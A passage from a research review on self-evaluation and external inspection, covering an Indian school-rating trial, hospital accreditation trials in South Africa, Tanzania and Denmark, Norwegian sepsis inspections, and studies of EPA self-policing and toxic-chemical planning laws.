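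Many interviewees saw the scheme as a data-collection exercise in which their job was to submit the rating and the plan on time. Officials recalled that the energy behind the scheme largely disappeared once the plans were written. Teachers and schools often said they lacked help with teaching and that nobody held schools to account. They did not report that the scheme had changed either problem.

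The coordinators were officially supposed to monitor and coach the schools, but other people in the system saw them as messengers who carried forms between the schools and the bureaucracy. Officials one level up made most of the local decisions. A coordinator could tell a head teacher that the school was weak in mathematics but had little power to do anything about it.

Senior officials tracked how many ratings and plans had reached the website, but not whether coordinators had helped schools or whether teachers had changed anything. The scheme worked only in the parts they tracked, which helps to explain why they regarded it as a success.

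This resembles the separation of formal structure from daily work that Meyer and Rowan described, and it is a clear case of ritualism. The interviews also revealed a practical reason for staff not to commit to the scheme. Education policies in the state changed often, and staff had learned to expect the government to abandon or alter any new one soon. Teachers would waste a lot of effort if they rebuilt their lessons around each new scheme, and they would usually lose nothing by filling in the forms and waiting.

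These interviews are better at showing how a failure happened than at proving its cause. People who know that a scheme achieved little may remember it as more pointless than it seemed at the time, and teachers complain of "too much paperwork" about many things. But the interviews closely match the measurements. The steps that produced a document took place, but the quarterly support, which senior officials did not monitor, mostly didn't.

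### Were missing incentives the reason?

Muralidharan and Singh stress that the scheme did not change accountability or incentives. Schools and coordinators learned about weaknesses but faced no consequences for ignoring them.

The economic models in the previous section would predict this. Assessors visited 93% of the schools and could tell good ones from bad ones, so faults were likely to be discovered, but schools faced no fine for them. A school that cared only about penalties would have had no reason to fix even a fault that everybody knew about.

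However, the trial did not vary incentives, so it can't show that their absence caused the failure. Schools also lacked support. IDR mentions that education departments were short of staff before the scheme gave them more to do. If coordinators had no time for follow-up visits, rewarding schools for improvement might not have helped much.

Other experiments suggest that information can sometimes change what officials do without new pay or penalties. In the experiment reported in *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption* (Mattsson, 2025), civil servants in Bangladesh and their supervisors received monthly scorecards on delays. On-time service rose by 11%, but bribes did not fall overall and rose for the better-performing officials. In India, giving officials easier access to information about benefit payments sped up delivery, according to VoxDev's *Overburdened bureaucrats,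 not corruption, are delaying public benefits in India* (2026).

These results count against the view that information is useless unless incentives also change. They are less of a problem for the narrower explanation that staff attend to what their superiors can see. The Bangladeshi scorecards showed supervisors the delay, which is a large part of what the public cares about, while senior officials in Madhya Pradesh saw that a plan existed. A supervisor's attention may be a kind of incentive even without a bonus, so the Bangladeshi experiment doesn't completely separate information from incentives.

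Another possibility is that the advice was too general. In a randomized trial reported in *Managing to Learn*, school managers received specific tools to reinforce an effective programme of teacher training. Management and learning improved, and fewer teachers left. Adding general management training further improved management but not test scores. A rating across seven areas, followed by a plan of a few pages, looks more like the general training than the specific tools. If the advice was too general, stronger incentives would have pushed schools to carry out plans that weren't much use.

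The evidence best supports the explanation based on what senior officials could see, because it accounts for the point at which the scheme stopped working. Missing incentives and the shortage of support probably contributed too, but how much each factor mattered cannot be determined from the trial.

### If a bad rating had consequences

Schools in both groups worked under the same weak supervision. In many systems that combine self-evaluation with inspection, a bad judgement can lead to a published grade, more visits or an order to correct a fault. The trial included no schools in that position, so its result may not apply to them.

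Write Y(0,0) for average learning with neither the scheme nor consequences, Y(1,0) for learning with the scheme alone, Y(0,1) for learning with consequences alone, and Y(1,1) for learning with both. The trial estimated

Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

and found roughly zero. A regulator that already has strong inspection wants to know

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

which could be positive even though the other difference is zero. Schools under threat of a bad grade might find a good diagnosis very useful. A trial that could settle this would need all four groups.

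The second difference could also be zero or negative. Strong inspection might already push schools to find and correct their faults, leaving little for ratings and plans to add. Attaching consequences to the ratings might also make them less accurate. Assessors in Madhya Pradesh produced informative ratings when nobody gained or lost by them. If a low rating had reduced a school's funding or prevented a coordinator's promotion, both would have had a reason to inflate it, and a school rating itself could have done so even more easily. Silberstein mentions a similar problem from research in Pakistan, where performance pay attracted better teachers and raised average test scores but also led teachers to teach to the test.

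## Randomized studies of accreditation and inspection in healthcare

In the Indian school trial, officials and outside assessors did the rating, and schools faced no consequences for ignoring their improvement plans. Some healthcare trials come closer to the usual combination of self-evaluation and inspection. In the South African trial, hospital staff rated their own hospitals. In the Tanzanian trial, clinics in both groups faced government inspectors who could threaten to close them. But each trial tested several activities together, so the interpretation of its results depends heavily on what the comparison group received.

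### Assisted self-evaluation in KwaZulu-Natal

In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa (COHSASA), a private non-profit organisation, to bring accreditation to its public hospitals. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues used the rollout for a randomized trial, reported in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (2003). They sorted the province's 53 public acute hospitals by size and drew 20 at random. Ten started the programme at once and the other ten waited about two years.

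The programme began with self-evaluation. COHSASA's facilitators explained the standards to hospital staff and helped them rate their hospital against about 6,000 criteria, in areas from resuscitation to laundry. COHSASA surveyors then checked the ratings and corrected any errors in consultation with the staff. The hospital received a written report on where it fell short and why, and the facilitators helped it run an improvement programme. This preparation usually takes 18 months to two years. At the end, surveyors who had not helped the hospital prepare spent about three days judging whether it deserved accreditation.

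COHSASA surveyors rated the waiting hospitals twice, as unobtrusively as they could, without showing staff the standards, reporting the results or offering help. The trial therefore compares hospitals that had both self-evaluation and external inspection with hospitals that had neither (B minus C in the earlier notation). It measures the combined effect of self-evaluation, feedback, expert help and inspection, and can't show how much each contributed.

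The average compliance score rose from 48% to 78% in the accreditation hospitals and stayed at 43% in the waiting hospitals, a difference in improvement of 30 points (95% confidence interval 23 to 37). Some accounts of the trial give a rise from 38% to 76%, but those figures cover only 424 criteria that COHSASA regarded as critical. The confusion comes from the trial report's abstract, which presents them as if they applied to all the standards.

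A separate research team measured eight indicators of hospital quality, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Indicator | Change in accreditation hospitals | Change in waiting hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' view of the hospital | +1.5 | −4.2 | +5.7 |
| Patient satisfaction | +4.6 | +3.1 | +1.5 |
| Explaining medicines to patients | +0.2 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Finding medical records | −7.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 |
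| Completeness of medical records | +2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Completeness of notes on operations | +2.5 | +4.4 | −1.9 |
| Labelling of medicines on wards | +15.8 | +4.0 | +11.8 |
| Sanitation | +3.1 | +5.5 | −2.4 |

The median difference is 2.4 points. Only the difference in nurses' views was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it is weak evidence of a benefit. If the programme had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The nurses also knew whether their hospital was in the programme, and their overall opinion was no higher in hospitals whose compliance scores had risen more.

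Compliance scores and direct observation gave different results for sanitation. In the accreditation hospitals, compliance scores rose from 37% to 73% for housekeeping and from 45% to 88% for infection control. Research assistants who visited the wards found soap in 42% of them in the first round and 44% in the second. The share of wards with working toilets fell from 85% to 77%, although more wards had towels and clean toilets. The standards required hospitals to establish systems and procedures, and a hospital can have an infection control system without having soap on every ward.

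This comparison is a little unfair to the programme because the two sets of measurements cover different periods. The researchers took so long to develop their indicators that they first used them about ten months after the accreditation hospitals' initial rating. The second round followed only eight or nine months later. The researchers would therefore have missed any improvement in care before their first round.

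Stuart Whittaker, Marie Muller and Marilyn Keegan raised this objection in a commentary printed with the trial report, and also criticised the fieldwork planning. Whittaker was COHSASA's chief executive and Keegan its communications manager, so they had an interest in the result, but the timing was a real problem.

One way around this problem is to ignore the first round and compare the two groups only at the end, assuming that randomization made them similar at the start. On that comparison, the accreditation hospitals were ahead on all eight indicators, with a median lead of about four points and a lead of 32 points for the labelling of medicines. This looks better for the programme than the main analysis, but the accreditation hospitals had also started five points ahead on the compliance score, before the programme could have had any effect. A four-point lead may therefore only reflect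 chance differences between the groups. The labelling result is harder to attribute to chance and may be a real improvement that the main analysis understated.

The trial was also small for this purpose. The researchers had calculated how many hospitals they needed from an expected gain of about 25 points in the compliance score. Even the 11.8-point difference in labelling could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The trial is therefore strong evidence that the programme raised compliance scores, but it can't rule out moderate improvements in care. It also provides no evidence about deaths or infections, which the researchers had planned to count, because hospital records were too unreliable.

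Salmon and colleagues considered whether the hospitals had not gone far enough in the accreditation process. Full accreditation required a score of at least 80% in every service, and only one hospital achieved it before the study ended. That hospital showed no significant improvement on the quality indicators either. More convincingly, they also suggest that hospitals probably began with standards they could meet without involving doctors or changing daily work, such as having written job descriptions and procedures posted on the wall.

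Hospitals where nurses felt more involved in decisions ended up with lower compliance scores, which doesn't fit well with the theory that self-evaluation works through commitment. Salmon and colleagues suggest that the most successful hospitals may have been those where doctors and managers took charge of the preparations. The correlation is weak evidence because there were so few hospitals, but it does suggest that a hospital can do well at accreditation without most of its staff taking part.

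### Mentoring and improvement plans in Tanzania

COHSASA later helped design the standards for SafeCare, a programme for clinics and hospitals that could not meet international accreditation standards. The non-profit organisation PharmAccess runs SafeCare in several African countries. *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021) tested the programme in 237 church-run and for-profit private facilities in Tanzania, more than half of them small dispensaries.

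PharmAccess staff rated every facility at the start. The 119 facilities in the comparison group received only a simple report of their rating. The other 118 also received an improvement plan listing what to do and who on the staff was responsible, along with mentoring visits, training and a chance to apply for a loan. The trial therefore isolates the effect of planning and support after an outside assessment. As in the Indian trial, the providers did not rate themselves.

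Tanzania's government had begun to inspect all health facilities and award them stars, and it threatened to close those that failed to improve. The Indian schools faced no such consequences for a bad rating. The government inspected nearly all the facilities in both groups during the trial, so the comparison between them is close to Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the effect of plans and support when a bad rating has consequences. This comparison was missing from Madhya Pradesh.

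It is only an approximation, because the government inspectors also gave facilities an improvement plan, though without mentoring, and 73% of facilities took part in at least one quality programme run by another organisation. The comparison group therefore received quite a lot of what SafeCare offered.

After about two years, facilities in the programme had an average compliance score of 55.2%, against 50.8% in the comparison group. The difference of 4.4 points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.7) but small. Scores in the comparison group had risen by 8.7 points since the start, about two-thirds as much as in the programme group. The raters worked for PharmAccess and knew which facilities had received support, which might have made them slightly generous when scoring those facilities.

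The researchers measured care by sending healthy fieldworkers to the facilities as undercover patients. Managers had agreed to the visits but didn't know when they would happen. Each fieldworker described the symptoms of asthma, tuberculosis, a cold-like infection or a fever that was not malaria, and recorded what the staff did. Across 909 visits, the undercover patients received correct treatment 27.0% of the time in the programme's facilities and 29.2% of the time in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was −2.8 points, with a confidence interval from −8.6 to 3.1, so a gain of more than about three points is unlikely.

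Other fieldworkers watched staff with real patients and noted whether they took the right precaution, such as using a new needle to draw blood, each time there was a risk of infection. Staff knew they were being watched but not why. They took the right precaution 56.9% of the time in the programme's facilities and 54.7% in the comparison facilities. The difference of 2.2 points is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.07), though it became significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex and the type of risk. Staff cleaned their hands on only 8.6% of the occasions that called for it in the programme's facilities and 6.6% in the comparison facilities.

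The measurements of care are much better here than in the South African trial, but the programme was weaker. Facilities received an average of 3.1 mentoring visits instead of the planned five, and 0.6 training sessions instead of two. Only two of the 118 facilities took out a loan. King and colleagues put the cost at just over $8,000 per facility. Staff liked the programme, and their main complaint was that the mentors came too rarely.

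A programme that barely changes the compliance score can't show much about whether a large change would improve care. King and colleagues tried to address this by comparing facilities regardless of which group they were in. Those with higher ratings were somewhat more likely to treat the undercover patients correctly (a rank correlation of 0.23) but no better at preventing infection. Better-run clinics may be better at both paperwork and diagnosis, so the correlation with correct treatment does not mean that raising a clinic's score would improve its treatment.

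### Danish general practice

Denmark made accreditation compulsory for general practices (family doctors' clinics) between 2016 and 2018. IKAS, the institute whose palliative care standard the Danish hospital had tried to meet, ran the scheme. It drew lots among the country's 98 municipalities to decide which practices would go first, so the rollout was a randomized experiment.

*Accreditation in general practice in Denmark* (Andersen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) explains that IKAS wrote to each practice a year before its accreditation date and expected it to start work on the standards at once. The 16 standards covered matters such as prescribing, hygiene and access to appointments, and there were 64 indicators, according to the interview study *Experiences of accreditation impact in general practice*. In the preparation year, a practice had to work out how it met each indicator and write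 detailed procedures for tasks such as renewing prescriptions. It sent these documents to the surveyors, who then visited and asked further questions.

This was a looser form of self-evaluation than in KwaZulu-Natal, because practices could prepare however they liked. Some parts of the standards deliberately left room for doctors to reflect on their own work. IKAS also provided model guidelines on a website, which would have saved conscientious practices time but also made things easier for those that just wanted the documents. Practices that failed faced no penalty, but IKAS published their results.

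The main trial compared 604 practices due for accreditation in 2016 with 648 due in 2018. It therefore measures the effect of going through preparation and a visit earlier. The later practices would have begun to prepare when their letters arrived in 2017, so the difference between the groups should shrink from then on. The trial cannot separate the effect of the preparation year from the effect of the visit.

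Andersen and colleagues planned to measure clinical effects using national registers, so that practices could not influence the results through their own reporting. Their main outcome was the number of medicines prescribed to patients over 65, which they hoped accreditation would reduce because older people who take many medicines often suffer side effects. In 2024, Pedersen and colleagues reported small reductions in medication.

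The fall in prescriptions is one of the few hints in these trials that accreditation can change what doctors do, and it can't be an effect of better record-keeping. It is less certain whether patients were better off, because the registers did not contain the diagnoses needed to judge whether a particular patient should have had a particular medicine. Doctors may have stopped unnecessary drugs or some useful ones. It seems more likely that they stopped unnecessary ones, since the standards called for a yearly review of prescriptions for patients with chronic illnesses.

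*Does accreditation of general practice promote patient-reported quality of care?* (Riisgaard, Waldorff and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence that accreditation improved patients' ratings of their care. In January 2018, when practices in some municipalities had already been accredited and those in others had not yet been, 3,609 people who had seen their doctor in the past year rated the care they received. Ratings were slightly lower for accredited practices, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

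Patients were significantly less satisfied with the practice as a whole where accreditation had taken place in 2017. Their odds of giving a higher rather than a lower rating were about 19% lower than in municipalities still waiting for accreditation (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.97). Satisfaction was not significantly lower in practices accredited in 2016. Accreditation may have temporarily taken time away from patients, in which case satisfaction would recover later. But the 2017 difference was the only significant result among six comparisons, so it may well be due to chance.

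Only about 8% of the patients had heard of accreditation, so few can have been judging the scheme itself. Riisgaard and colleagues knew which municipality patients lived in but not which practice they used, and a few would have had a doctor in another municipality. By the time of the survey, the practices still waiting for accreditation were also supposed to be preparing for it. If preparation already helped or annoyed patients, the comparison would underestimate the effect of accreditation.

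The lack of a benefit isn't very surprising, because the standards were not written mainly to please patients. One standard did require practices to survey patients at least every three years, but a practice met it by doing the survey, whatever the results.

### Inspectors who measured treatment in Norway

The most encouraging results come from inspections that measured treatment directly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients should ideally receive antibiotics within an hour of reaching hospital. From 2016, Norwegian inspectors examined how emergency departments handled sepsis at 24 hospitals serving about three-quarters of the population. *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment* (Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020) compared care before and after the inspections.

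The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which inspectors eventually visit every hospital, in random order. Hospitals still waiting serve as a comparison for those already inspected. But inspectors announced their visits two to six months ahead, so some hospitals may have started to improve before the visit. That would make the effect of inspection look smaller than it was.

The inspectors read the hospital's procedures, reviewed patients' records from two periods before each visit, interviewed staff, published a report and required the hospital's managers to correct any problems. They reviewed records again eight and 14 months after the visit. This follow-up was much stricter than in some of the ordinary Norwegian inspections described earlier.

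After the inspections, five of 11 measures of care improved significantly. The odds of receiving antibiotics within an hour roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.16, 95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.55). If half of patients had received them in time before, about 68% would have afterwards. Patients were also more likely to see a doctor in time, to have vital signs and blood lactate (a warning sign of severe sepsis) checked within an hour, and to be properly observed.

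The effect on patients' health is unclear. Deaths within 30 days fell from 11.1% to 10.5%, and the average stay from 7.1 to 6.2 days, but neither change remained significant once the researchers adjusted for the calendar year. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.80, compatible with either a modest benefit or serious harm. Most of the data came from periods when either none or all of the hospitals had been inspected, so it was hard to distinguish the effect of inspection from a general trend.

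The same difficulty affects the improvements in care. Husabø and colleagues adjusted those measures for calendar year only if that made the statistical model fit better. Better record-keeping might also explain part of the change, because they counted tests and observations missing from the records as not done. They argue that this is unlikely to matter much, since the electronic record captured most such information automatically. They left missing times out of the antibiotic measure, so that result doesn't depend on the assumption.

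*Pasienter med sepsis* (2019), a follow-up report from the national supervision authority, Helsetilsynet, shows that some hospitals audited their own records between the inspectors' visits, but that this was not a standard part of the programme. The inspectors carried out the reviews at eight and 14 months themselves. They could also take a hospital's own measurements into account, and they praised one hospital for making them. In another case, they asked the hospital to measure its own waiting times and judge whether it had corrected the fault.

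Ullevål hospital in Oslo provides the best description of what this could involve. In autumn 2016, inspectors found that patients were getting antibiotics too late. The hospital told its staff and taught doctors and nurses about sepsis. In March 2017, an improvement team collected the observation charts of 450 of the roughly 500 patients admitted through the emergency department in one week. Sixteen had a suspected infection and signs that they were seriously ill. A specialised team had received four of them, and the other 12 had gone through the normal route, where only about one in ten got antibiotics within an hour.

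These numbers are tiny, but they convinced the team that the inspectors had been right and that telling and teaching staff had not solved the problem. The team recommended a separate procedure for receiving patients with suspected sepsis, with staff trained to follow it. Here the self-evaluation cycle worked as its supporters hope. Importantly, the hospital measured what happened to patients instead of checking whether it had a procedure. However, this is a single case, described by a senior doctor who worked there.

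Before the inspections, managers in many hospitals didn't know how long patients waited for treatment. The inspections may therefore have worked partly by making hospitals look at a problem they had neglected, as economic models of self-auditing would predict. But the study didn't randomize which hospitals measured their own performance, so it can't show whether self-measurement helped. It estimates the combined effect of inspection with strict follow-up and whatever self-evaluation the hospitals did.

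The success was also incomplete. According to Helsetilsynet, inspectors were satisfied enough to close just under 40% of the cases after the review at 14 months, although most hospitals had worked hard on the problem. The only measure of care that got worse was the quality of the written handover when patients left the emergency department, which inspectors had not emphasised or required hospitals to report on. Like the neglected follow-up visits in Madhya Pradesh, this suggests that organisations attend to what their superiors check.

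### The reviews

*External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), a systematic review from the healthcare research network Cochrane, searched for studies up to June 2015 and found only two that met its criteria. One was the KwaZulu-Natal trial. The other followed infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, before and after an inspection programme in English hospitals. Infections were already falling when the inspections began, and the inspections did not speed up the fall.

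Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as very low. They were uncertain whether accreditation even raises compliance scores, while Salmon and colleagues thought they had clear evidence that it does. The reviewers criticized the South African trial because it was small, it was unclear whether the assessors knew which group each hospital was in, and the groups had different starting scores and were measured at different times.

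These criticisms are fair but seem too harsh on the compliance result. A five-point difference at the start can't explain a 30-point difference in improvement, and the waiting hospitals hardly changed in any of the services assessed. Possible bias among the assessors is a more serious concern, because they worked for or under contract to the organisation whose programme was being tested. Even so, only extraordinary favouritism could have produced the whole rise. The low rating is easier to accept for the eight quality indicators, where the timing and the small sample matter much more.

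The review was too early to include the Tanzanian, Danish and Norwegian studies. King and colleagues later searched for studies, up to the end of 2019, of accreditation and similar schemes in private facilities in poorer countries. They found three randomized trials, all with little or no effect on clinical quality, and three non-randomized studies with mixed results. The non-randomized studies may have overestimated the benefits if better facilities were more likely to join.

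### A trial of self-evaluation alone

| Study | What the comparison group received | Effect on compliance score | Effect on service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and colleagues | Two ratings, with no feedback or help | +30 points | Median of +2.4 points on eight indicators |
| King and colleagues | An outside assessment and a simple report, plus government inspection | +4.4 points | None clear on treatment or infection control |
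| Danish general practice | A later accreditation date | Not measured | Slightly less medication; no gain reported by patients |
| Husabø and colleagues | A later inspection date | Not measured | Five of 11 care measures better; effect on deaths unclear |

In both trials that measured compliance scores and service quality, the scores improved more clearly than the quality. This would be expected if staff were producing documents for the inspector without trying to improve care, but it does not prove that they were. Hospitals may have improved their systems first and not yet improved patient treatment, and the South African trial was too short to exclude this. In Tanzania, programme staff thought that better scores would improve care more at the higher levels, which few facilities had reached.

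The Norwegian result suggests that the choice of standard matters. A hospital can meet a requirement to have a sepsis procedure without treating anybody faster, but if the standard measures how many patients received antibiotics within an hour, the hospital has to treat patients faster or falsify its records. Norway's inspections also differed in their narrow subject, repeated checks and legal authority, so the choice of standard may not be the main reason for their success. It would still be sensible for a regulator to adopt measures of treatment, since a self-evaluation can use them as easily as an inspection can.

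None of these studies varied self-evaluation while keeping inspection the same. The waiting hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal lacked both, the Tanzanian facilities did not rate themselves, and the Danish and Norwegian comparisons varied the timing of the whole package. A regulator could run such a trial fairly easily. It would inspect every provider on the same schedule, randomly choose which ones also had to complete a self-evaluation cycle, and send undercover patients to both groups. Providers in the comparison group would no doubt do some informal checking before an inspection, so the trial would measure what the formal requirement adds.

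Such a trial would be difficult because it would have to be large. King and colleagues calculated that four undercover visits to each of 240 facilities would give them an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point improvement in correct treatment. The number of visits needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a three-point improvement would take about nine times as many, or more than 8,600. Results for different patients at the same Tanzanian facility were almost unrelated, so a regulator could visit the same few hundred facilities repeatedly instead of recruiting thousands. Using prescription registers like Denmark's would cost even less, but only works for the parts of care they record.

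## Statistical studies of factories and hospitals over time

Regulators seldom run randomized trials, so researchers usually use records of what providers did. American pollution records are unusually useful because inspectors visit factories, factories report their own toxic releases every year, and some factories also promise the regulator that they will audit themselves. Researchers can therefore compare inspected factories that made this promise with inspected factories that didn't, a comparison that none of the healthcare trials provides.

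The difficulty is that the factories chose which group to be in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers averaged 10 accidental spills a year before they started auditing themselves and 8 afterwards, while other factories went from 16 to 15. In the later period volunteers have seven fewer spills, but they already had six fewer before they audited anything. A method called difference-in-differences compares the changes instead:

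(8 − 10) − (15 − 16) = −1

The estimated effect is one spill fewer per year. The subtraction removes any difference between the groups that stays constant, such as newer equipment, but not one that appears at the same time as the auditing. For example, if a careful new manager signs a factory up for the programme and also replaces its old valves, the estimated effect of the programme will include any reduction in spills due to the new valves.

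As with the Indian schools, matching each volunteer factory with similar ones accounts only for differences that were recorded, and the arrival of a careful manager usually isn't.

Organizations that volunteer to evaluate themselves are not always the best run. *Turning Themselves In*, a study of why companies disclose their own violations to the EPA, found that facilities were more likely to do so if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the agency had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Some of these facilities might have improved under that pressure even without auditing themselves.

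### Factories that reported themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for firms that disclose their own violations, and firms that use it are supposed to audit themselves regularly. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) treated disclosure as a facility's commitment to police itself and asked whether facilities that disclosed then had fewer accidents.

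The researchers chose this policy because admitting a violation is risky, whereas many voluntary programmes require so little of members that joining reveals almost nothing about a company. One EPA programme gave its members motivational posters and press release templates regardless of their results. By contrast, a former EPA lawyer said that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", and one inspector reasoned that a facility with one mistake was probably making others. Still, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, the disclosed violations involved reporting more often than emissions.

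For each facility that disclosed, Toffel and Short looked for others in the same industry with exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. The researchers followed them from two years before the disclosure to five years after. They also allowed for permanent differences between facilities and, in the analysis of accidents, for changes in employment and production.

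They measured environmental performance by the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, from causes such as ruptured or overfilled tanks. An audit could plausibly change this number. A regulator in New Jersey gave the example of the bank that must surround a storage tank and be large enough to hold the tank's contents. If an audit leads the company to keep the bank in good repair, a ruptured tank does less damage.

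After disclosure, accidental releases fell by 20% compared with the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%, even though the EPA had not promised fewer inspections as a reward and its official position was that auditing did not replace inspection.

Both effects came mainly from facilities with no violations or enforcement actions on file in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

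| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | Clean record | Recent violation or enforcement action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accidental releases | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, possibly chance |
| Odds of any accidental release in a year | 45% lower | 7% lower, possibly chance |
| Number of inspections | 23% fewer | No clear change |

The differences between the two columns in the number of releases (p = 0.06) and in the odds (p = 0.09) fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so self-policing may have helped facilities with poor records a little too. The evidence that inspectors treated the two groups differently is stronger (p = 0.02).

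### How far to believe the fall in accidents

Factories report their own accidental releases, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. A factory that starts auditing may notice and report spills that it used to miss, which would hide part of the improvement. Or it may leave out a few spills to protect its new reputation, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Factories may also have disclosed after an unusually bad year. A serious spill might prompt both an audit and a disclosure, and the following years would then look better even if the audit achieved nothing. Toffel and Short matched facilities on their inspections and violations but not on their past accidents, so the matching does not rule this out. They found no sign that accidents had been changing differently in the two groups before disclosure (p = 0.37), which is some evidence against this explanation, but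 such a test can miss a modest difference.

The fall in inspections matters too, because the added effect is defined for providers with the same amount of inspection. Write S for the effect of self-policing when inspection is unchanged and I for the effect of having fewer inspections. The study estimates

S + I = −20%

If inspections prevent accidents, having fewer of them should cause more accidents, so self-policing itself must have reduced accidents by more than 20%. In this respect, the study is more likely to understate the benefit of self-policing than to exaggerate it.

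In the journal version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that facilities complied better with regulations after disclosing, and concluded that these facilities had earned their lighter treatment. Improved compliance is harder to interpret than a fall in accidents. If inspectors make 17% fewer visits and find violations at the same rate per visit, recorded violations fall by 17% even if nothing changes at the factory, unless the analysis accounts for the drop in visits. By contrast, a factory is supposed to report an accidental release whether or not an inspector comes.

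The result is also better than most in this field. Toffel and Short noted that most earlier studies had found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement, and that a few had linked it to worse performance. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides reviewed voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that participants improved no more than non-participants. Many of those programmes required very little of their members, whereas companies using the Audit Policy had to disclose their own violations, and inspectors continued to visit them afterwards.

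### When companies kept their promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which facilities self-policing works for, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The commitment they studied was again the one that came with the Audit Policy. They treated it as a symbolic act, which a company might or might not follow with better practices and compliance.

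Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

Economic models of self-auditing also predict that surveillance matters, since a company benefits from looking for faults only if somebody else might find them. Surveillance of competitors may matter because auditing costs money, which puts a company that does it properly at a disadvantage if its rivals can safely neglect it.

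Surveillance helps and threats don't because the two work at different moments. A company that signs up because it faces a penalty may have what it wanted as soon as it signs. A company that signs up without that threat presumably had some other reason, perhaps that its managers thought auditing was worth doing, and they can then use routine surveillance as an argument for continuing to pay for it.

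The association between threats and poor follow-through is compatible with two explanations, which have different consequences for policy. Threats may bring in companies that never meant to change. In that case, a regulator that stopped threatening would have fewer participants with a better average record, but the air would be no cleaner. Alternatively, threats may damage the motivation of companies that would otherwise have made a real effort, which is closer to Short and Toffel's own argument. In that case, dropping the threats would improve what those companies do.

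The finding is discouraging for schools and hospitals, which often have no choice about self-evaluation. If companies follow through less when they commit under threat, staff who evaluate themselves because the law requires it might do so less seriously than volunteers would. The finding about past compliance is more discouraging, because regulators most want to improve the weakest providers. These providers may also lack the skills to evaluate themselves. For example, a factory that has never kept its permits in order may not have anyone who could carry out a competent audit.

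One response is to admit only providers that already perform well. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, does this in its Voluntary Protection Program, which began in 1982 and exempts firms from routine inspections if they have comprehensive safety management and low injury rates. More than twenty years later, according to a government audit that Toffel and Short cite, OSHA still lacked the data to assess fully how well its voluntary programmes worked.

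Rewarding good providers with fewer inspections is risky if surveillance is what makes them keep their promise. The 2008 study is somewhat reassuring because facilities with clean records had 23% fewer inspections and also 23% fewer accidental releases, so the reduction in inspections evidently did not cancel the benefit. This does not show that inspections could stop altogether, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

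### Planning required by law

A study can avoid the problem of volunteers by looking at a legal requirement that applies to everyone. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risks from toxic chemicals. The laws did not specify which equipment to use or how far to cut emissions.

Researchers call this management-based regulation. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, also describe a private example, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Its members must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but the programme sets no required level of safety. The state laws required something close to school self-evaluation. A plant had to examine its own work and write a plan for improving it, though it did not rate itself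 against a list of standards.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the laws with those that were not. Plants subject to the laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source, instead of treating or disposing of the waste afterwards.

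Selection is still possible, but at the level of the state. Legislatures that passed planning laws may have cared more about pollution, and they may have tightened other rules or paid for more inspections at about the same time. The large number of plants offers less protection against this than it seems to, because only 14 states adopted a law. If pollution fell in a few of those states for other reasons, the fall would appear across thousands of plants at once.

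The other difficulty is that a plant can stop reporting a chemical while still releasing it. Bennear's data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register in which plants record their own releases. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount in a year, which ranges from 10 to 25,000 pounds depending on the chemical. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use of a solvent from 10,200 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 500 pounds to 485, it no longer has to report the solvent. Anyone who treats the missing entry as zero will record a fall in releases of 500 pounds when the real fall was 15.

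To check for this possibility, Bennear examined the number of chemicals that plants reported as well as the weight they released. The increase in prevention at source also makes it less likely that changes in reporting explain the whole improvement, since a plant that had merely slipped under a reporting threshold would have no particular reason to change its processes. However, the plants also reported the prevention figures themselves, so these figures support this conclusion but don't independently verify it.

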